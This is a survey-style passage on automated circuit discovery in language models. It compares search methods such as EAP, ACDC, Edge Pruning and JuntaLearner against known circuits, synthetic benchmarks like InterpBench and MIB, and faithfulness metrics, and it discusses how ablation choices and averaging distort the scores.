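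Bhaskar and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.9 million edges, using 32 H100s. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". When the prompt gave instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79% of the questions correctly, against 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges answered 87% correctly, against 89% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model handles both kinds of prompt in partly the same way. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of the circuit by hand and call a full interpretation challenging, so how the model does the task remains unknown.

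### Searching without corrupted prompts

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, also train a weight $\lambda_i$ for every part, but they replace the corrupted activation with random noise:

$$\hat{h}_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\, \varepsilon_i$$

The noise $\varepsilon_i$ has the same mean and variance as the part's activations $h_i$ on the task's own prompts. The loss is the KL divergence from the original model plus a penalty on how much information gets through the noise. The trade-off between these two terms is known as the information bottleneck. Parts that can be noisy without harming the output end up with low weights, and the user keeps the parts with the highest weights.

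Researchers don't have to design corrupted prompts for the search, although Bian and colleagues still used some to evaluate the finished circuits. In the IOI task, swapping names in the prompts lets researchers distinguish heads that carry a name from heads that carry a position. Noise scrambles both kinds of information together, so a part's weight can't show which kind it carries.

Bian and colleagues report that IBCircuit finds better edge circuits than ACDC and EAP on both IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small. When they selected heads instead of edges, IBCircuit did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than, and they suggest that a task with many acceptable answers may be harder for it to learn. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model they tested, IBCircuit's circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges had a higher logit difference than EAP's. Even a 30,000-edge circuit, which is under 2% of that model's edges, is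 far too large for a person to explain edge by edge.

### Parts that depend on one another

Learned masks would keep one of the two redundant heads, but probably not both. Once A is in the circuit, adding B makes the circuit larger and barely improves its match with the model. Any method that looks for the smallest sufficient subgraph has this bias.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) instead look for parts whose joint corruption destroys the behavior. Corrupting A and B together does far more damage than corrupting either one, so this objective favors including both. The title refers to the "Hydra effect", in which later parts of a model compensate for a part that researchers have disabled.

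To deal with such backups, they corrupt components in sets, so a head and its backup can fail together. They can also hold some later components, called witnesses, at their values from the clean run, which prevents those components from reacting to the corruption. In the IOI circuit, ordinary patching gave the name movers as a group an effect of 0.14 and the backup name movers 0.74, which would suggest that the backups contribute most of the effect. Averaged over many choices of witnesses, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

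Trying every possible set would take far too long, so their program, JuntaLearner, learns which sets to try. It gives every candidate a score and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw several sets of $k$ candidates, favoring those with high scores.
2. Corrupt each set, with any chosen witnesses pinned, and measure how far the logit difference falls.
3. Use gradients to raise the scores of candidates whose inclusion makes the fall larger.

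The set size $k$ starts large and shrinks. Large sets reveal effects that appear only when several parts fail at once, and small sets help to distinguish the members of a successful set. Finally, the program ranks the candidates by the gradients it recorded during the search.

The number of model runs JuntaLearner needs depends on the length of training, not on the number of candidates, which saves time on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head separately took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was 2 to 8 times slower than patching.

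The improvement in quality is less clear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the methods on how much of the behavior disappears when they corrupt the top-ranked heads, with extra weight on small circuits. Across 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 with one setting per model and 0.67 with settings chosen separately for each task. Exact single-head patching averaged 0.64, and the better variants of EAP and EAP-IG averaged 0.56 and 0.51. Pinning all the eligible witnesses lowered every score on GPT-2 Small and Llama; on Qwen3-1.7B it made the circuits more specific to their task but worse in other respects. Shrinking the set size helped on all three models, so the evidence for corrupting parts in sets is stronger than the evidence for witnesses. The main experiments covered only attention heads, so they don't show how well the method handles interactions that involve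 MLP blocks.

### One search policy for many behaviors

All the methods so far start from nothing for each behavior. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a single policy that prunes circuits for many behaviors. At each step, the policy can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut everything that leaves one node, or stop. Its reward for a step is the change in

$$\Phi = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - c\,\max(0,\, f^* - f)$$

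where $k$ is the number of edges left out of $K$, $f$ is the circuit's faithfulness and $f^*$ is a target. The first term rewards small circuits, and the second is a heavy penalty for falling below the target. The policy does not see the whole graph: EAP-IG first reduces GPT-2 Small's 32,000 or so edges to the 3,000 with the highest scores. Khadka left out one well-studied behavior, induction, because a faithful circuit for it needed about 16,000 candidate edges.

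Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviors, four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion, then froze it and applied it to seven others, including gendered pronouns and simple logic puzzles. Four of the seven circuits had a faithfulness between 0.82 and 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. A further 80 rounds of training on each new behavior brought all seven to 0.89 or above. Policies trained from scratch for 200 rounds typically still produced circuits about 1.65 times as large, which is good evidence that some pruning skill carries over from one behavior to another.

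The policy does not yet compete with ACDC as a practical tool. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviors that Khadka compared. For gendered pronouns, its circuit had 67 edges and the policy's had 390. One use of the policy takes about 2,500 model runs, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC, but training it took around 600,000, so it would save computation only after about 100 behaviors. The extra training for a new behavior takes another 40,000 runs, more than ACDC's entire search. Khadka tested only GPT-2 Small.

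Khadka states that MechRL automates "the search alone, not the interpretation", and the same is true of every method in the table below. Each returns scores, a subgraph or both, but no explanation of what the parts compute.

| Method | Output | Cost for one behavior | Largest model in its paper | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Edge scores and subgraph | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | GPT-2 Small | Closer than ACDC to published circuits on 2 of 3 tasks |
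| EAP-IG | Edge scores and subgraph | About 5 times EAP | Pythia-2.8B | At least as faithful as EAP on six tasks |
| RelP | Component scores | Same as EAP | Qwen2-7B | Correlation with patching up from 0.006 to 0.956 in the best case |
| Edge Pruning | Subgraph | About 50 minutes on GPT-2 Small | CodeLlama-13B | 2.65 times fewer edges than ACDC on IOI |
| IBCircuit | Weights and subgraph | One training run | GPT-2 XL | No corrupted prompts in the search |
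| JuntaLearner | Ranking of heads | 14–16 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 to 7 times faster than exact patching on that model |
| MechRL | Subgraph | 2,500 runs, after 600,000 for training | GPT-2 Small | One policy reused on seven new behaviors |

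## Tests against circuits that are already known

The most direct way to test a search program is to run it on a behavior whose circuit is already known and count the edges it gets right. Researchers treat this reference circuit as the correct answer. Either experts have worked it out by hand, or someone has built a model to contain it.

### Grading a search edge by edge

Conmy and colleagues treated each search as a classifier that labels every edge as in the circuit or not, and computed two rates:

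$$\text{true-positive rate} = \frac{\text{reference edges kept}}{\text{all reference edges}} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{other edges kept}}{\text{all other edges}}$$

As the threshold rises, ACDC keeps fewer edges, so its true-positive and false-positive rates both fall from near 1 to near 0. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for many thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 if some threshold separates the reference edges perfectly from the rest, and about 0.5 if the search does no better than chance.

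The AUC scores a method without requiring a choice of threshold, but it can make a search for a small circuit in a large graph look more accurate than it is. The IOI reference circuit has 1,041 of GPT-2 Small's 32,923 edges. Suppose a search keeps 80% of the reference edges and only 5% of the others, which would be a good point on the curve. It keeps 833 reference edges and 1,594 others, so about two thirds of the edges in its circuit are wrong.

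### ACDC's results in 2023

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing and HISP on five tasks. Three were IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. The other two used tiny compiled models, one that computes the proportion of tokens so far that are "x" and one that reverses a list. The first three AUC columns below show results with corrupted activations, and the last shows ACDC with zero ablation.

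| Task | Reference edges | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP | ACDC, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 37 | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.906 |
| IOI | 1,041 | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.701 |
| Proportion (compiled) | 10 | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reverse (compiled) | 15 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | 1.000 |

ACDC did best on the three language tasks, but the results depend heavily on the settings. Zero ablation gave perfect recovery on the compiled models but made ACDC much worse on IOI. It probably works well on compiled models because most of their activations are zero, so deleting an unused edge changes nothing. When ACDC optimized each task's own metric instead of KL divergence, its AUC fell to 0.589 on IOI and 0.461 on Greater-Than. Someone studying a new behavior has no known circuit to test the settings against,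 so they can't tell this way which settings work.

The paper's best-known result comes from a single run on Greater-Than. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and together they covered all five types of component in the published circuit. That precision is impressive, but the reference has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of them at best. The run also used the task's own metric, which had an AUC of 0.461 over all thresholds, so one good circuit is weak evidence of how the method does at other thresholds.

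On IOI, the main run returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It missed the negative name movers. A search that maximizes the logit difference would be expected to delete these heads because they work against the right answer, and ACDC didn't find them at any threshold with that metric. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds, along with several heads that are not in the published circuit.

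Conmy and colleagues also ran a control that needs no reference circuit. They shuffled a trained network's attention weights and MLP biases, which destroys the behavior but preserves general statistics such as the average size of the activations. They then used each method to search this reset network for a subgraph that matched the original network's output. Since the reset network no longer contains the algorithm, any match is spurious.

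They ran this control on induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence, in a two-layer model. All three methods matched the output much better on the trained network, so they pick up something real. But HISP and subnetwork probing with zero ablation also improved the match on the reset network, and subnetwork probing with corrupted activations did so to some extent. Conmy and colleagues concluded that HISP and subnetwork probing are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist. The control can be used to detect a method that invents a whole circuit, but not one that adds a few spurious edges to a real circuit.

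### When the reference is wrong

Conmy and colleagues put "ground-truth" in quotation marks and call it "not 100% reliable", because the researchers who identified the known circuits report gaps in their own understanding. Wang and colleagues, for instance, say their IOI circuit fails the hardest of their tests.

Turning a published circuit into a list of edges adds further guesswork. Wang and colleagues described links between classes of heads. To get the 1,041 edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every member of one class to every member of the next, and added all the links between these heads and the MLP blocks, which the original study had not analyzed. Many of these edges were therefore never tested individually. For Greater-Than, the published circuit included every earlier connection into the queries of certain heads. These would have made up more than half of the reference, so Conmy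 and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLP blocks. If a search finds one of the omitted edges, it counts as a false positive even though the edge is in the published circuit.

The docstring task shows that ACDC can disagree with the experts' circuit because the experts' circuit is wrong. ACDC kept a head that was missing from the experts' main list, and the experts later added it to improve their circuit's performance. ACDC also left out two heads on the list that turned out not to matter on these prompts.

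In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) looked for similar problems in the IOI reference. They replaced the output of one part of GPT-2 Small at a time with that part's output on another prompt, and counted how often the model's answer changed. It changed 2.8% of the time on average for parts in the reference and 0.9% for the rest, but some parts outside the reference had larger effects than some inside it. This comparison excludes the first MLP block, which was unstudied and whose replacement changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

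This is good evidence that the reference circuit omits parts that matter, but weaker evidence that the low-scoring heads don't belong in it, since the backup name movers can hide the effect of replacing a head.

A difference in method can also look like an error. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared seven earlier studies, including those behind all three language references, and found that each used a different ablation procedure. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit with average values at specific token positions, while ACDC uses values from a corrupted prompt at every position. These procedures remove different information, so they could favor different circuits even if nobody made a mistake. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that different combinations of method and metric find different sets of IOI heads, and that none recovers the whole published circuit.

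### Models built to contain a circuit

To avoid relying on experts' circuits, researchers can build a model around a circuit they choose. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented the compiler behind the two tiny models above. It takes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. Operations on each position separately become MLP blocks, and operations that gather information from several positions become attention heads. The proportion program has two steps, shown here for the input a, x, b, x:

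1. An MLP block marks each "x", giving 0, 1, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages the marks up to each position, giving 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, arranges the parts in layers and writes the weights. Because the architecture alternates attention layers and MLP blocks, the compiled model also has one of each that does nothing. A good search should leave these out. The program determines both the correct circuit and the correct explanation of what each part computes.

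The drawback is that compiled models look very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. Gupta and colleagues therefore used each compiled model as a template for training a new transformer. They assigned every part of the program to an attention head or MLP block in the new model, which usually had spare heads with no assigned role. The training penalizes three kinds of error:

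- **Wrong response to a swap.** The trainer replaces one variable's value with its value on another input, in both the compiled model and the new one. The two outputs should still match.
- **Leakage.** The trainer does the same to a part with no assigned role. The output should not change.
- **Wrong answers.** The new model should perform the task when nothing is altered.

InterpBench is a set of 86 models trained by adding a leakage penalty to an existing method. Without the penalty, parts of a model outside the intended circuit affected its output. 85 of the models come from compiled programs, and one comes from a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

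On one task, the weight distribution had a KL divergence of 0.16 from an ordinarily trained model's, compared with 6.87 for the compiled version. The models also behaved more like ordinary ones when Gupta and colleagues ablated the parts that ACDC rejected.

Even these circuits are not known for certain. In the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues examined most closely, parts outside the circuit had almost no effect under the kind of swap used in training. Zero ablation gave a different result in some of these models, and in the worst case, zeroing a typical part outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", although zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

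### Scores on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on those 16 models. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on nodes, whereas the earlier comparison on published circuits was much less conclusive. EAP came last. ACDC would have a higher AUC than EAP about 91% of the time if a model were picked at random for each method.

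That last result is hard to reconcile with EAP's earlier success against ACDC on published circuits. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. The benchmark may therefore have put EAP at a disadvantage.

Tan and colleagues reran the methods in 2026 on 16 models, 15 from InterpBench and one they trained themselves, and this time EAP did well. They also measured precision (the share of kept edges that are correct) and recall (the true-positive rate) with each method limited to at most the number of edges in the true circuit. The table shows medians.

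| Method | AUC | Precision at true size | Recall at true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Subnetwork probing (edges) | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |

A typical ACDC circuit of the right size lacks over 40% of the correct edges, despite an AUC of 0.979. The true circuits are small, with a median of 5.7% of the model's edges, so a few highly ranked wrong edges can displace many of the correct ones. The researchers also needed the true circuit to determine the right size, and nobody has that for a new behavior.

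The ranking of the methods is also sensitive to how the curves are built. The AUCs in the table use every available threshold. When Tan and colleagues used ten fixed circuit sizes instead, EAP-IG ranked first.

For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained another model to contain a known IOI circuit. The best method, a variant of EAP-IG, reached an AUC of 0.81. Exact patching of each edge reached only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores, even though EAP and EAP-IG are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer prompts because it is slow, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. EAP also scores edges separately but reached 0.73, so the second reason can't fully explain the low score. It is difficult to conclude more from a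 single model.

Known circuits can also serve as training data. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which takes a graph as its input, on 25 models with known circuits and then tested it on their 16 test models. Its median AUC was about 0.95, but at the true circuit size its recall was 0.462, lower than ACDC's.

### What small algorithmic models leave out

The models in Tan and colleagues' test set had a median of 262 edges and a maximum of 1,520, a small fraction of the number in GPT-2 Small. They were also less varied than the size of InterpBench suggests. Tan and colleagues considered 84 program-based models but excluded 48 whose circuits duplicated those of eight others, and one that was defective. When they tried to add cases by applying the same training procedure to 30 more programs, 21 of the resulting models failed to reproduce the program's behavior.

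Each InterpBench model performs only one task. In a language model, the same head may take part in many behaviors, so a circuit search has to separate the head's role in one behavior from its roles in the others.

Redundancy is another important omission. When training the 69 models they added after their main evaluation, Gupta and colleagues altered many unassigned parts at once to stop the models from learning backups. This makes the reference circuits more trustworthy, but high scores on such models would be weak evidence of how well a search handles components like the backup name movers.

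Matching edges also tests only localization. The programs specify what every part computes, and researchers have used InterpBench models to test AI agents that write explanations, but the AUC ignores what the parts compute. It also doesn't measure how well a circuit reproduces the behavior, and ranking circuits by faithfulness can give a different order.

Gupta and colleagues defend the benchmark by arguing that a method that can't find the right circuit in these small models won't find it in large ones. That is a sensible reason to take failures seriously, and missing over 40% of the edges when the circuit is the right size is such a failure. Success is harder to interpret because results on synthetic models may not transfer to ordinary ones, a concern that Bayat Makou and colleagues also raise. The transfer can't be checked directly because, as far as Tan and colleagues know, there is no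 established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

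## Tests that run the circuit without the rest of the model

Researchers can test a circuit's faithfulness without already knowing the correct circuit. They ablate the rest of the model and compare the circuit's output with the full model's. This works for any behavior in an ordinary language model, so it has become the usual way to judge a new circuit.

### Sufficiency and necessity

The usual faithfulness score is the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers:

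$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a metric such as the logit difference, averaged over the prompts. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every edge ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the full model, −3 in the empty circuit and 2.4 in the circuit. Then $f = 5.4/6 = 0.9$. A score above 1 means the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

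Running the circuit without the rest of the model tests sufficiency, which is whether the circuit alone can produce the behavior. A test of necessity instead ablates the circuit, keeps the rest of the model, and measures how much of the behavior disappears.

A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. If heads A and B back each other up, a circuit that contains only B is sufficient, but ablating it does little damage because A takes over. Conversely, replacing the output of the first MLP block in GPT-2 Small changes almost every IOI answer, but that block can't do the task alone because an MLP block cannot move information between positions.

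Researchers can also test sufficiency by running the model on the corrupted prompt and restoring the circuit's clean values. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that the clean signal can then reach the output through edges outside the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit during a clean run prevents this.

### Errors that cancel in the average

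Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts, the circuit's is 5 on one and 1 on the other, and the empty circuit's is 0 on both. The circuit is wrong by 2 each time, but its average is 3, so

$$f = \frac{(5 + 1)/2 - 0}{(3 + 3)/2 - 0} = 1.0$$

Averaging the absolute errors instead would give 2 and reveal the problem.

The published IOI circuit has this weakness. Wang and colleagues reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference, or about 3.1 out of 3.56. Miller and colleagues calculated the percentage separately for each sentence and found that the middle half of the percentages could span as much as 50 points. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. A score that high can occur when the full model barely prefers either name, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero.

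The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

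### How the ablation changes the task

Miller and colleagues tested three published circuits and found that the scores depended heavily on how they ablated the rest of the model. They list six choices that researchers make, often without discussing them.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Whole heads and MLP blocks, separate queries, keys and values, or neurons |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths |
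| Replacement value | Zero, an average, a value from another prompt, or noise |
| Token positions | Every position, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Remove the clean signal, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

The IOI circuit's 87% score came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages, treating each token position separately. But Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as specific links, or edges, between heads, and ablating whole heads leaves many other edges between the remaining heads in place. Miller and colleagues matched that description better by ablating every edge outside the circuit, and the median score rose to well over 100%. Scores fell when they ablated at every token position. Scores also fell when they used values from another sentence instead of averages, although this drop was not statistically significant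 when they ablated edges.

Even small details of the data affected the score. Sentences that began with the repeated name scored higher than those that began with the indirect object, and averaging over more sentences raised the score.

The circuit for completing Python docstrings was also sensitive to how it was tested. Its discoverers reported that it gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model, when they replaced the outputs of the other heads with values from another prompt. In tests that ablated edges instead of heads, the circuit did much better with average values than with values from another prompt. Restricting it to the token positions in its published description lowered the score considerably, which suggests that some of the computation happens at other positions.

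The third circuit shows how the replacement value can matter so much. It comes from Pythia-2.8B and concerns whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. If researchers ablate the whole model with averages, it is right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing among three sports. If they use values from a prompt about someone who plays a different sport, accuracy falls to 0%, because those values favor a wrong answer. The circuit alone also scores 0% on this test. (Its discoverers were looking for the place where the model recalls the sport, so this does not refute their finding.)

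Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. Zero ablation on IOI removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to compute that too. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to select the right name. The best circuit for a set of prompts therefore depends on the ablation used.

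In the ACDC paper's compiled model that computes the proportion of "x" tokens, one edge carries only token positions. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, but not when the replacement value comes from another prompt of the same length. Conmy and colleagues searched with values from other prompts but graded the results against a reference that included such edges. Miller and colleagues used a reference that matched the ablation in the search, and made all three methods (ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP) work on edges. The methods then recovered the circuits of both compiled models perfectly. ACDC's low scores on these models in 2023 are therefore weak evidence about the quality of its search.

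Some of the six choices have a right answer. For example, researchers should test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges. Other choices depend on what the researcher wants to know, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research, warns that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods.

### Statistical tests of six published circuits

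Judging whether a score of 0.87 is good enough requires a standard. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) sets explicit standards and applies them to the circuits that the ACDC paper used as references, and to an induction circuit. Its three strictest tests work as follows.

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. With the tolerance that Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit may score higher on 40% to 60% of prompts.
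- **Independence.** After ablation of the circuit, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score on it. Any dependence means that the rest of the model still has information relevant to the task.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. To decide what counts as mattering, they add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of deleting an edge from one of those. A circuit fails if one of its own edges has no more effect than these presumably useless ones typically do.

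| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the circuits that someone had built into a model passed every test. The two circuits from GPT-2 Small failed all of them. The induction and docstring circuits did somewhat better, but they come from much smaller models.

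A pass means the test found no violation, but a weak test can miss one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real problem. The equivalence test also ignores the size of each win. The circuit above with logit differences of 5 and 1 wins once and loses once against a model with 3 and 3, so it looks perfect by this criterion.

Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's without making either less faithful, so both circuits failed the minimality test. Some of the extra edges may not have come from the original researchers, because the tests used edge lists that Conmy and colleagues had derived from the published circuits.

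Two easier tests compare a circuit with random ones, which Shi and colleagues built from random paths between input and output. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits contain only about 3% and 1% of the model's edges, but they were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90%. Even with 90% of the edges, a random circuit is almost certain to lack something essential. The published circuits are therefore far better than chance, though they fall short of the ideal.

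The necessity results were less consistent. Ablating any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But for IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the circuit with values from corrupted prompts also did more damage than ablating the whole model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

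### The MIB benchmark

MIB, a benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, provides the common tasks, models and ablations that researchers need to compare search methods rather than single circuits. It includes the model with a known circuit and four ordinary language models, GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and grade-school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

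Each method provides circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. Let $C_k$ be the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges. The benchmark approximates two integrals:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, measures how far their performance is from the full model's in either direction, so 0 is best. If $f$ is 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, CPR is 1.0, a good score, but CMD is 0.5. CMD is more relevant for explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

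CMD detects errors that cancel across circuit sizes, but not errors that cancel across prompts, because $f$ is an average over prompts. It also gives small circuits little weight. If a method's circuits failed completely below 2% of the edges and matched the model perfectly above that, CMD would be only 0.02. In GPT-2 Small, 2% is about 650 edges, so the circuits that a person could realistically explain hardly affect the score.

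In the original comparison, Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG and a mask-learning method did well, that circuits made of edges beat circuits made of whole nodes, and that patching with corrupted prompts beat other common ablations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) later reported on a competition in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods.

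Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their parallel version averaged the scores from EAP and two variants of EAP-IG. Another version started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores, and a hybrid averaged all four sets of scores. Nikankin and colleagues improved how scores are used to choose the circuit's edges. They recalculated EAP-IG's scores on resampled prompts and removed edges whose scores changed sign, since these help on some samples and hurt on others. They also reserved part of the circuit for edges with positive scores. The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output.

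The table gives some of the results on the private test set, which contestants could not see.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG (blended inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
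| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

All these methods do better than random scores, which give a CMD of about 0.7. On GPT-2 Small, though, the best methods have CMDs too close to tell them apart.

The hybrid ensemble's two scores on that model must come from different circuits. If $f$ averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43, yet the CMD is 0.03. The circuits that perform the task most strongly are therefore very different from those that behave most like the model. A method that leads on CPR may not be the better choice for explaining the model.

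The newer methods don't outperform plain EAP on every task. On the harder science questions in Llama-3.1, EAP did better than both variants of EAP-IG, with a CMD of 0.18 compared with 0.22 and 0.37. On multiple choice in the same model, Nikankin and colleagues' method had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for EAP. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, and note that the teams left many combinations of model and task untested and that the competition did not compare running times.

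The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later reported that, on Llama-3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three of the five tasks and the second best on the other two. The paper compared RelP with the methods in the original MIB paper, so the results don't show whether RelP beats the competition entries.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

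Benchmarks like MIB use faithfulness to identify better circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether faithfulness can do this. The study compared pairs of circuits of the same size, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more of the model.

They used four tasks with published circuits (IOI, Greater-Than, docstring completion and predicting the letters of an acronym) and ten InterpBench models. For each circuit, they first calculated the KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts. They then ran the circuit on 100 new prompts, replacing the values on the ablated edges with values from other prompts, and counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model. For Greater-Than, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a valid later year. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the lower KL divergence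 does worse on the new prompts.

In the first experiment, which involved no search, Geng and colleagues replaced parts of the reference circuits with parts from outside them, from a single part up to 75% of the circuit. When they ablated with values from other prompts, KL divergence misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the four language tasks. With zero ablation, the rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuit with the better score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse. No ablation method was consistently the safest. When they compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation misranked 3.9%.

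They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method found. The table's second column shows how often the KL divergence misranked a pair on the four language tasks, and the third shows the average loss from following the score in those pairs.

| Method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Average loss (points) | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros |
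|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Subnetwork probing (edges) | 13.2% | 2.0 | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The KL divergence is informative with values from other prompts, since random guessing would misrank about half of the pairs. With averages, it is little better than guessing at choosing among EAP-IG's circuits.

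The losses in the third column are small. On 100 test prompts, a loss of one or two points is one or two prompts, so some of these misrankings may be chance. EAP-IG's high rate also partly reflects the quality of its circuits, which averaged 98.1% on IOI and 99.7% on Greater-Than, leaving little difference to detect. KL divergence and matching answers measure different things. A tiny change in probabilities can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied, while a much larger change elsewhere may not affect the answer.

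These objections don't explain the larger failures, such as the 25-point losses on Greater-Than. Changing the metric doesn't remove the problem either. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between search results on the language tasks, the KL divergence, the logit difference and the difference in probabilities all ranked the worse circuit higher, and in 144 of those the loss was at least 5 points.

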